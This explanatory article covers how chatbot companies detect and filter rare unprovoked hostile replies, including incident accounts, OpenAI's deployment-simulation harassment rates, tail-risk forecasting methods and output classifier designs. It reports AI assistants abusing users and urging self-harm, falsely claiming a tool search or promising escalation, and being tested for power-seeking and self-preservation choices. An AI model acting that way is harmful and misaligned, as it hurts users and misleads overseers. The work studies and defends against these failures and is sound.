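# Production monitoring and output filtering for rare hostile chatbot replies

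## What a rare hostile reply is, and the checks it passes on its way to a user

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Tencent's Yuanbao run on large language models, which write text a small piece at a time, picking each piece partly by chance from a weighted list of likely continuations. Developers train the assistants to be polite, and in ordinary use they nearly always are. Very occasionally, though, an assistant answers a harmless question with a hostile reply, meaning a message that insults, threatens or demeans the user, or urges self-harm, when nobody asked for such text.

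Companies test their models before launch, but a test of practical size will usually miss a failure this rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test with 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. So companies also watch production traffic, the real conversations of a launched product. They use software to score replies for harm, review stored conversations, take reports from users, and change the model or its instructions when something goes wrong.

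### Three users who asked for nothing of the kind

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework on the problems of aging adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him that he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please." Tom's Hardware reports that the message came after about 20 prompts on the welfare of the elderly. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’* describes the last prompt as a muddle of what appeared to be pasted homework text.

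Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. In a further statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, the company described "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". Some people online suspected that the user had planted the reply, perhaps by building a custom Gemini persona, but Google did not blame the user when Futurism asked.

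"Non-sensical" is a poor description of a coherent reply that opens with "This is for you, human". The abuse also seems to have been repeatable. PPC Land reported, from screenshots on X, that another user continued the conversation with the words "But I don't want to" and got more abuse in several drafts. (Its article contradicts itself on whether the third draft was abusive or offered crisis resources.) Someone else claimed that the abuse came "pretty often" when the prompt ended in a stray space, and stopped after a short wait or a change of account. These are social-media posts, not controlled tests, but they suggest a less comforting reading of Google's phrase, that an incident can be specific to one conversation because that conversation repeatedly produces abuse.

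A conversation's elicitation probability is the chance that a newly generated reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Averaging this probability over all production traffic gives the generation rate, the share of replies that are hostile before any filtering. A generation rate of one in a million could mean that every conversation carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one conversation in a million is almost certain to go wrong and the rest are safe. Users would receive the same number of hostile replies in either case. If the risk is concentrated in a few conversations, engineers can reproduce the failure by rerunning one of them, but if it is spread evenly, even many reruns of a conversation that failed would probably produce no hostile reply.

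The same question applies to Yuanbao, which Tencent has built into its messaging app WeChat and which tens of millions of people use each day. In January 2026 a user with the handle Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording of a coding session. He was trying to fix a sticker feature that ignored double-clicks, according to Capital News' *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (2026). By his account in The Star's *It’s HAL out there*, Yuanbao insulted him twice within two hours, with lines such as "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" Tencent attributed this to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Li's *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (2026) reports that the company checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply and that no employee had written it. TechNode wrote that several users had such recordings,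 while the other reports mention only one user.

A low probability of insults does not easily explain two in two hours. If each reply had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being an insult, and the user received fifty replies in that session, the chance of two insults would be about 1 in 800 million. Yuanbao has enough users that very unlikely events sometimes happen, but a cause that lasted through the session is more likely. If both insults came in the same conversation, the first may have contributed to the second, because a model takes the whole conversation so far as input for its next reply. A thread on Google's developer forum, *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, illustrates this effect with LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. After a user rewrote some of its earlier replies as insults, the model produced "Die. Just die already" with no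 further editing.

On Chinese New Year's Eve in February 2026, a man in Xi'an asked Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao for a greeting picture. He made about five requests because he disliked the early results, and none contained a banned word, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). The last picture had an obscene insult to his mother in place of the New Year blessing. TechNode reported that Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn interactions. The insult was part of the image, so a filter that scored only the written text of a reply would have missed it.

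All of the explanations come from the companies. Google and Tencent hold the logs, and neither has published the detail an outsider would need to tell whether the risk is spread evenly across conversations or concentrated in a few.

### Unprovoked, requested and extracted

Stories about "toxic" chatbots often put these cases together with two different things. One is offensive text that a user requested. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery firm DPD got its support chatbot to swear and, at his request, to write a poem about how terrible the firm was. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* introduced the episode as a chatbot insulting a customer. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found the same pattern in a collection of 52,002 prompts and replies. Only 13 pairs scored above the midpoint of its toxicity scale, and the most toxic included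 answers to prompts like "Generate an insult using alliteration."

The other is text that someone extracts by deliberate attack. Researchers do this to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes automated versions, in which one language model learns to write prompts that make another produce toxic text. It also reports that early models often produced toxic text within 25 samples from harmless prompts. Today's assistants still produce unprovoked toxic text, but rarely.

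Real incidents do not always fit into one category. In July 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X after a faulty update that stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the replies came without prompting. xAI said that the update had made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". A count of hateful replies from those hours would combine unprompted replies with ones that echoed users' posts or complied with their prompts.

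*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) examined by hand 500 conversations with high toxicity scores from a public 2023 collection. It identified the most toxic message in each conversation and traced who had prompted it. In most cases, a human had demanded or provoked the message. Assistants produced toxic text spontaneously in "very rare cases", and the examples given are sexual or violent stories, not insults to the user. All the angry outbursts came from humans. The models were mostly small and are now three years old, so the proportions may not carry over. The finding that users invite most toxic text fits the DPD case and the alliterated insults.

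A hostile reply to an abusive user is a borderline case. 24tv.ua's *Исследование*, a Russian-language summary of a report in The Guardian, describes an experiment in which researchers fed ChatGPT pieces of real quarrels. Its replies grew harsher as the rudeness went on and in some tests included threats. A linguist quoted in the article cautioned that this happened only under specific conditions and is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) treats provoked outbursts as a separate behaviour, triggered by insults or by a user who "repeatedly rejects/criticizes the model's work". The second trigger would cover the man in Xi'an, who only wanted a better picture. But people normally ask assistants for changes, so his case belongs with the unprovoked ones.

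This distinction determines where a filter can find evidence of hostility. A company can run a classifier on the user's message before the model answers. If the user asked for an insult, the message contains the request, and an attack often leaves traces such as strange formatting or an elaborate role-play set-up. When hostility is unprovoked, the evidence first appears in the reply. A question about double-clicks contains no warning, and an input check strict enough to stop the Gemini conversation would also block other people's homework questions.

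Even a reply that says "Please die" can be ambiguous, because it may be a line in a play that the user is writing. A program that reads only the reply cannot tell, and company statistics often do not separate the two cases. The harassment category that Williams and colleagues track covers abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group, whether or not the user wanted it. The harassment rate is therefore probably much higher than the rate of hostile replies that users did not want.

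### The path of one reply

After the model wrote the Gemini message, an output classifier could have checked it. This is a program that scores the assistant's reply for harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or flags it. Google states that Gemini has safety filters against disrespectful and violent content, so either the filters gave the message a low score or the system did not act on a high one. No public information shows which happened. Scoring and blocking are separate decisions. In the forum thread about LearnLM, a user reported that the line "Die. Just die already" carried a high content warning, but he could still read it. Another member advised him to turn the safety setting up.

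Once the student had seen the reply, later checks could only protect other people, or protect him from future replies. His sister told CBS News that he was lucky to have her support at that moment, since someone alone and thinking of self-harm might have taken it very differently.

The company's systems normally keep a log of the conversation. Staff can review a selection of these logs, which is called log sampling, and can give much of the reading to an LLM grader, a language model instructed to label replies under a written definition. Tencent's log check in January was easier because the company already knew from a complaint where to look. Without a complaint, reviewers have to search, and the tools for this can be better than users' experience suggests. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged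 in a delusion for nearly a month, and found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags the messages Brooks had received.

A user may also report the reply. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* invite feedback and point to reporting tools. The student's family reported the reply to Google and also posted the conversation on Reddit. Both Yuanbao users posted publicly too, and Tencent apologised in the comments. Complaining to the assistant itself achieves less than users may think. When Brooks demanded that OpenAI hear about his case, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler counts among its false promises.

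Last, the company may apply a fix. It can block the conversation from continuing, as Google did; rewrite the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation); or roll back the model, replacing the faulty version with the previous one. Tencent announced "optimisation" in January but apologised again in February.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A classifier, a grader and a human reviewer can each miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Four measures describe these errors. As an invented example, a batch of 1,000 replies contains 10 that are truly hostile.

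| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful replies that the check catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 2 of 10, or 20%, and always equals one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, 12 of 990, or about 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, 8 of 20, or 40%. A higher threshold would remove some of the 12 false alarms, but the check would probably miss one or two more harmful replies.

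Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the check treats each kind of reply. Precision also depends on how common hostile replies are. If π is their share of all replies, then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

In the table, π is 1%, which is far too high for unprovoked hostility. If π is one in a million and the check is unchanged, then out of a million replies the check catches 0.8 hostile ones on average and wrongly flags about 12,100 harmless ones. A reviewer would read roughly 15,000 flagged replies for each hostile one caught. A company that blocked every flagged reply would also withhold all of those harmless ones.

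All four measures also depend on what counts as "truly harmful". Schneider and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's moderation classifier on 8% of their 500 conversations. They judged 4.6% not toxic at all and 3.4% toxic only in some contexts, so the classifier's precision for toxic text was about 92% on that sample. Its precision for hostile replies would have been close to zero, because a human had asked for or provoked nearly all the toxic text it correctly found.

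## How often assistants produce harmful replies

Calculating a filter's precision requires π, the share of replies that are hostile, and only the company that runs an assistant has the conversations to measure it. OpenAI has published some figures from the deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues, which mainly aimed to forecast, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. The study's categories are broader than hostile replies as defined here, so its figures are at best a rough upper bound on π.

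### Old conversations, answered afresh

The researchers began with past conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model. They picked user messages at random and deleted everything that came after each one. A candidate model then wrote the next reply, and an LLM grader (GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length) decided whether it fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool. The share of replies in each category was the forecast of how often that misbehaviour would occur after release. Once the candidate was released, the researchers ran the same grader over its real replies and compared the results.

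The analysis used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier versions. The table gives the production rates per 100,000 assistant turns (messages), with the forecast for GPT-5.4 in the last column.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
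| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

For GPT-5.4, harassment comes to about one reply in 1,600, hate to one in 2,600 and self-harm to one in 27,000.

Harassment more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and hate more than tripled. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In 200,000 conversations, a self-harm rate of 5.0 means ten replies, and chance could have made it seven or thirteen. The rise in harassment from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could be chance too. Rates also changed within versions, and in the median category they changed more within a version than from one version to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks, so these rates reflect the whole product, including the model, at that time.

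An older kind of test is a poor guide to how often models produce harassment in ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, give results on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The share of replies to these prompts that failed for harassment rose from 24.1% with GPT-5 to 29.4% with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reported "light regressions" in the GPT-5.1 card. The rate in production rose 2.2-fold between the same two models. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its rate in production, and OpenAI warns in that model's card that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

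### What the harassment rate counts

An appendix to the study defines hate as attacks on protected classes, and harassment as other abuse or threats against people. Williams and colleagues do not say whether text that the user requested counts. As worded, the definition would cover the DPD chatbot's poem about its own employer, or a cruel text message that a user wanted to send to an ex. The graders may be more lenient. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that they check replies against the relevant company policy, which can contain exceptions that a one-line definition leaves out.

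So unprovoked hostility towards the user makes up an unknown part of the 63.4, probably a small one if the pattern that Schneider and colleagues found in older conversations still holds. The self-harm rate is even less useful, because the appendix defines that category as "unsafe assistance" with self-harm or suicide, which suggests that it covers replies to people who asked for such help. A message telling a student to die fits better under harassment.

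Williams and colleagues also do not say whether their production sample includes replies that a filter blocked, so the production rates could describe replies before or after filtering. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.4 card that its forecasts concern what the model itself writes, "without accounting for any other parts of OpenAI's safety stack". If the production sample excludes blocked replies, the true generation rate is above 63.4, and the forecast of 36.5 was too low by more than the difference between these figures.

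The sample leaves out a good deal of traffic:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex, and the API through which other companies build on the models
- conversations with file attachments

It also covers only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and not the "Instant" models that OpenAI releases alongside them. Someone who wants the assistant to write something vicious might well use a Temporary Chat, in which case the full harassment rate would be higher. That would change the rate of requested abuse, but there is no obvious reason for Temporary Chats to contain more unprovoked abuse than other chats.

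OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is this rare. If the grader wrongly labelled 3 harmless replies in every 10,000 as harassment, those mistakes would account for 30 of the 63.4 per 100,000. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which uses other figures OpenAI has published about ChatGPT's responses, repeats the company's warning that small differences in measurement can change low rates significantly.

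### How far off the forecasts were

For harassment, the simulation was less accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. That assumption gave an estimate of 56.0, much closer to the production rate of 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. An estimate derived from the challenging prompts was also closer, at 47.6. The simulation also predicted a slight fall, whereas the production rate rose slightly.

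The simulation consistently found a little over half of the harassment that later appeared in production. It forecast 38.6 for GPT-5.1, against an actual 70.4, and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, against an actual 56.0. Multiplying the next forecast by 1.8 could correct for this error, although three releases are a short record to rely on.

The method looks better across all categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might appear as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger. The biggest miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher.

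Among the disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by at least half between two versions, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Over all 20 categories, however, the GPT-5.4 results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than simply assuming no change.

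They published the hypotheses and a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before looking at the production results, they improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts. For harassment, the forecast in the system card, equivalent to 46.6 per 100,000, was closer to the actual rate than the forecast in the final analysis.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations again to find out where the errors came from. In principle, this should have reproduced the production rates, but it often didn't, and the mismatch explains most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how the simulation and the live product generated text, which they say they have since fixed.

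### Other assistants

OpenAI has continued to run this kind of test, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on representative prompts. Much less evidence is available for other companies' assistants. In May 2024 Google claimed that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million queries. GPT-5.4's harassment rate alone is more than 4,000 times as high, though the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because few people ask a search engine to write them an insult, and a short summary of web pages has fewer chances to go wrong than a long conversation. Google's figure is also more than two years old and covers a search feature, not Gemini.

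People who want an estimate for chatbots in general have had to extrapolate from OpenAI's figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does this, but notes that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025, so any error in applying its figures to other chatbots now has a bigger effect on the total.

Outsiders could instead run the simulation themselves. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of how two models handle harassment in general. It would help little with unprovoked hostility, which may well occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI does not expect even its own version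 to work below that rate.

### Why a few conversations carry most of the risk

To estimate how often rare harmful replies occur, researchers have turned from counting them to measuring the elicitation probability of each conversation x, which is the probability that a reply to x shows the harmful behaviour. It is written p(x) or simply p. Researchers estimate p(x) by sampling many replies to the same x, because one reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time.

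The probability of a harmful reply varies enormously, even between questions that mean the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had about a 1 in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The chance rose to about 1 in 700 with the worst of the 25 rewordings, which differed only in tone and asked what "strategies" the user could "employ" to do this "on account of their gender".

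When probabilities are spread over so many powers of ten, the largest ones dominate any average. If ten conversations have elicitation probabilities of one in 10, one in 100 and so on down to one in 10 billion, the first contributes 90% of the expected number of bad replies, and the last six together contribute about 0.01%.

Concentration does not require any single conversation to be very dangerous, however. The chance of at least one bad reply across n conversations is

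1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and this can approach certainty while every p stays small, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found in their experiments. An engineer who reran the riskiest conversation in such a set might still get a polite answer a hundred times in a row.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest values

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing had gone wrong. They begin by estimating p for each of, say, 1,000 test queries, and convert it into a score,

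ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then rank the queries. The top score has one query in 1,000 at or above it, the next has two in 1,000, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method fits a straight line through the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, one follows the line to the point where S equals 1/n. The score at that point is

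ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)) turns it back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value tends towards one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. Far enough out in a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line.

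As an invented example, suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 10⁻⁵, the riskiest has p = 10⁻³, and the fitted line passes through both. Going from the riskiest query in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 then multiplies the size of the exponent by 0.6, from 5 to 3. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.6 again, giving 1.8 for 10,000 queries and about 1.1 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about 8% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

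The researchers tested this method by generating up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous request, making forecasts from small subsets and comparing them with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimating is the worse mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model.

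For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute that without generating thousands of replies. This measure misses the many other ways a model can say the same harmful thing. The forecasts were still reasonably accurate in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers generated real replies. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

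Forecasting for a real assistant requires extrapolating much further than these experiments did. Their largest deployment was at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. With 1,000 test queries, the ten fitted points range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, and a billion queries is a million times beyond the last point. Over that distance, a small error in the slope or a bend in the tail could change the forecast substantially.

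### Asking 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues began by estimating p from a large number of sampled answers, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' training. Each model answered every request once by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, then 10,000 times with the usual randomness. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

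| | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. For many of those requests, nearly all of the 10,000 answers were harmless. But if each question were asked only once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would appear equally safe, and Phi-4 nearly as safe, even though the three models behave quite differently over many tries.

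The judge may have mislabeled some of these answers as harmful. If it mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer from those errors alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such errors far less often, at least on Olmo's answers. But the more times each request is repeated, the more the result depends on the judge making almost no errors.

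Brute force is also expensive. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 tries will on average produce one, and an estimate based on one event is hardly an estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a general statistical technique for rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model, by adding a fixed push to its internal activity in a direction that leads to harmful answers. They collect answers from the unsafe copy, where harm is common, and then correct for having used the wrong model. For k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

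p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ) / p_unsafe(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the original model's probability of writing exactly that answer divided by the unsafe copy's. Suppose half of the unsafe copy's answers are harmful, and the copy was 5,000 times more likely than the original to write each of those. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

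The average is correct for any unsafe copy that could write everything the original could. But if the copy differs too much from the original, the estimate becomes erratic because it depends mostly on a few answers with huge weights. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two close, either by blending the copy's word choices with the original's or by having the copy start an answer and the original finish it. They choose the settings by trying different ones on a tenth of the requests.

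With these precautions, importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so OpenAI could apply it to ChatGPT but an outside researcher could not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on models that do not reason before answering, and only on single questions, whereas the incident with Gemini came after about 20 prompts.

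### From harmful requests to harmless questions

Most of this evidence comes from requests that a model ought to refuse, but the definitions and formulas apply to any request. One can estimate p for a homework question or a dangerous one, and in either case a single polite answer is weak evidence that the next thousand will be polite.

Some of both teams' work concerned users with no harmful intent. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 ordinary system prompts, such as for a medical or sales assistant. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet under these prompts with multiple-choice questions that included a misaligned option, such as seeking power or preserving itself. From a small sample of prompts, they forecast how likely Claude would be to choose that option under the riskiest prompt in a much larger set, and what share of prompts would push that likelihood past 50%. The forecast for the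 riskiest prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. Where no prompt in the test had pushed the likelihood past 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful, the error was 14 points, against 18 for the bell-curve method. Angell and colleagues tested for flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as brute force for every number of answers they tried.

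These rates, including the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, do not measure how often a model would become hostile to a student who asked an ordinary question. A harmful request invites a bad answer, so a model that gives one does so because its training failed to prevent it. A question about caring for the elderly does not invite abuse at all. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing even flattery, which is a far more common fault than telling someone to die.

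The straight-line extrapolation may not carry over to ordinary traffic either. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, so the ten riskiest in the test were milder versions of the riskiest overall. Ordinary traffic is more mixed. If abuse comes from an odd condition that affects one conversation in a million, such as the stray space that one Gemini user blamed, a sample of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it. The line would then be fitted to the ten riskiest normal conversations and would describe the wrong population.

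Researchers still lack a way to find the rare conversations, as well as the rare replies within them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the first problem with importance sampling, which favours inputs more likely to trigger a chosen output and then corrects the estimate for that bias. With about 65,000 runs of a model, this gave useful estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling would nearly always have found nothing. But the models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of words or code, and the chosen output was a single word fragment.

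Williams and colleagues propose a similar method for real traffic as future work. It would sample more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct for the bias. Someone would have to decide which conversations those are, and a student's questions about the welfare of the elderly would probably not have been included.

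## Output classifiers: how they score a reply and what they miss

Nobody can yet predict which harmless conversations will end in abuse, so a company that wants to stop it has to check every reply. An output classifier can check each one automatically, usually in about a second or less.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers score several kinds of harm separately. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation model that OpenAI researchers built from a small GPT by replacing its last layer with eight scorers, each for one kind of harm, such as harassment, self-harm or violence. Each scorer produces a number between 0 and 1. If a company sets the harassment threshold at 0.7, the system blocks or flags a reply that scores 0.72 and lets through one that scores 0.68.

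*Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of 19 guard models (models built to judge whether text is safe), found no clear evidence that their scores are calibrated probabilities. A company therefore cannot assume that seven in ten replies with a harassment score of 0.7 are harassment, and has to choose its threshold by trying several on labelled examples. Some commercial filters return a verdict without a score, so their customers can't do this.

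Some guard models offer a coarser choice. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as harmful or harmless. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of moderation systems, found that the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of harmful replies when "controversial" counted as harmful and 88.8% when it counted as harmless. When a filter blocks a reply, most chatbots show a canned apology instead, according to Google's guidance for developers.

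The classifier can read the reply alone or the whole exchange, and the choice matters a great deal for detecting hostility. Comment Robert is a chatbot on the Chinese platform Weibo that replies to people's posts uninvited. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: a user hopes to win a lottery for concert tickets, and Robert answers, "May every city on your music map be marked 'sold out'." Read alone, this could be a kind wish to a touring musician, but it taunts someone who is hoping for a ticket. Context can also show that a reply that looks abusive is harmless, such as a line in a play.

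In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the reply alone, with a single classifier that reads both together. The share of production traffic that the system refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, and the system became harder to defeat, but it needed 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model to read the replies rather than from the added context.

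### Four designs

The simplest design is a small model trained on labelled examples. It is fast; the smallest Qwen3Guard took 0.05 seconds per reply in tests by Waibl and colleagues. It may also need few examples. Google reports that 200 labelled comments were enough to train a small version of its Gemma model to detect hate speech with an F1 score of 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best). The drawback is that the training labels fix the definition of harm. If the company decides to count sarcasm at the user's expense as harmful, someone has to label new examples and retrain the model.

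A general language model can instead read a written policy and judge each reply under it. Staff can then change what counts as a violation by editing the policy. The wording affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on 1,400 user messages. GPT-5.2 judged 93.9% correctly when asked only whether the message was harmful, 86.1% under a longer instruction written like a moderation policy, and 89.8% when that policy also listed harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instructions, rising from 74.5% with the short question to 84.5% with either version of the policy. A company therefore has to test its policy on the model that will apply it.

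*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which reports on the predecessor of BELLS-O, found that in early 2025, asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked better than using the specialised products on the market. It also found that models often answered questions that they labelled as harmful when asked to judge them, so a separate check can be useful even if the same model performs it. BELLS-O tested newer products and no longer found a gap between general models and specialised products in content moderation. The best systems of both kinds caught 93–96% of harmful text, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster.

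Prices differ more. Checking 1,000 replies cost $0.95 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.011 with the larger Qwen3Guard when it processed many replies at once. At a billion replies a day, GPT-5.2 would cost $950,000 a day and Qwen3Guard about $11,000.

The third design does without a separate model. While an assistant writes, its network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (the small piece of text it handles at each step). A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

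score = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The assistant has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model the size of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

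The researchers had to solve two problems in training the probe. First, one odd token can produce a high score by chance, so they averaged the probe's raw output over 16 tokens. Second, their labels described whole exchanges, while the probe scores every token. An exchange that ends badly may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless, so they gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, the probe did almost as well as a classifier they had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

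Another probe, Latent Guard, did much worse when *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested it on matched sets of harmful and harmless prompts. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 62% of the harmful prompts and 56% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model from Meta, flagged 57% of the harmful prompts but only 7% of the harmless ones. Both probes look for dangerous requests or answers, so neither result shows whether a model's activations look unusual when it is about to insult someone.

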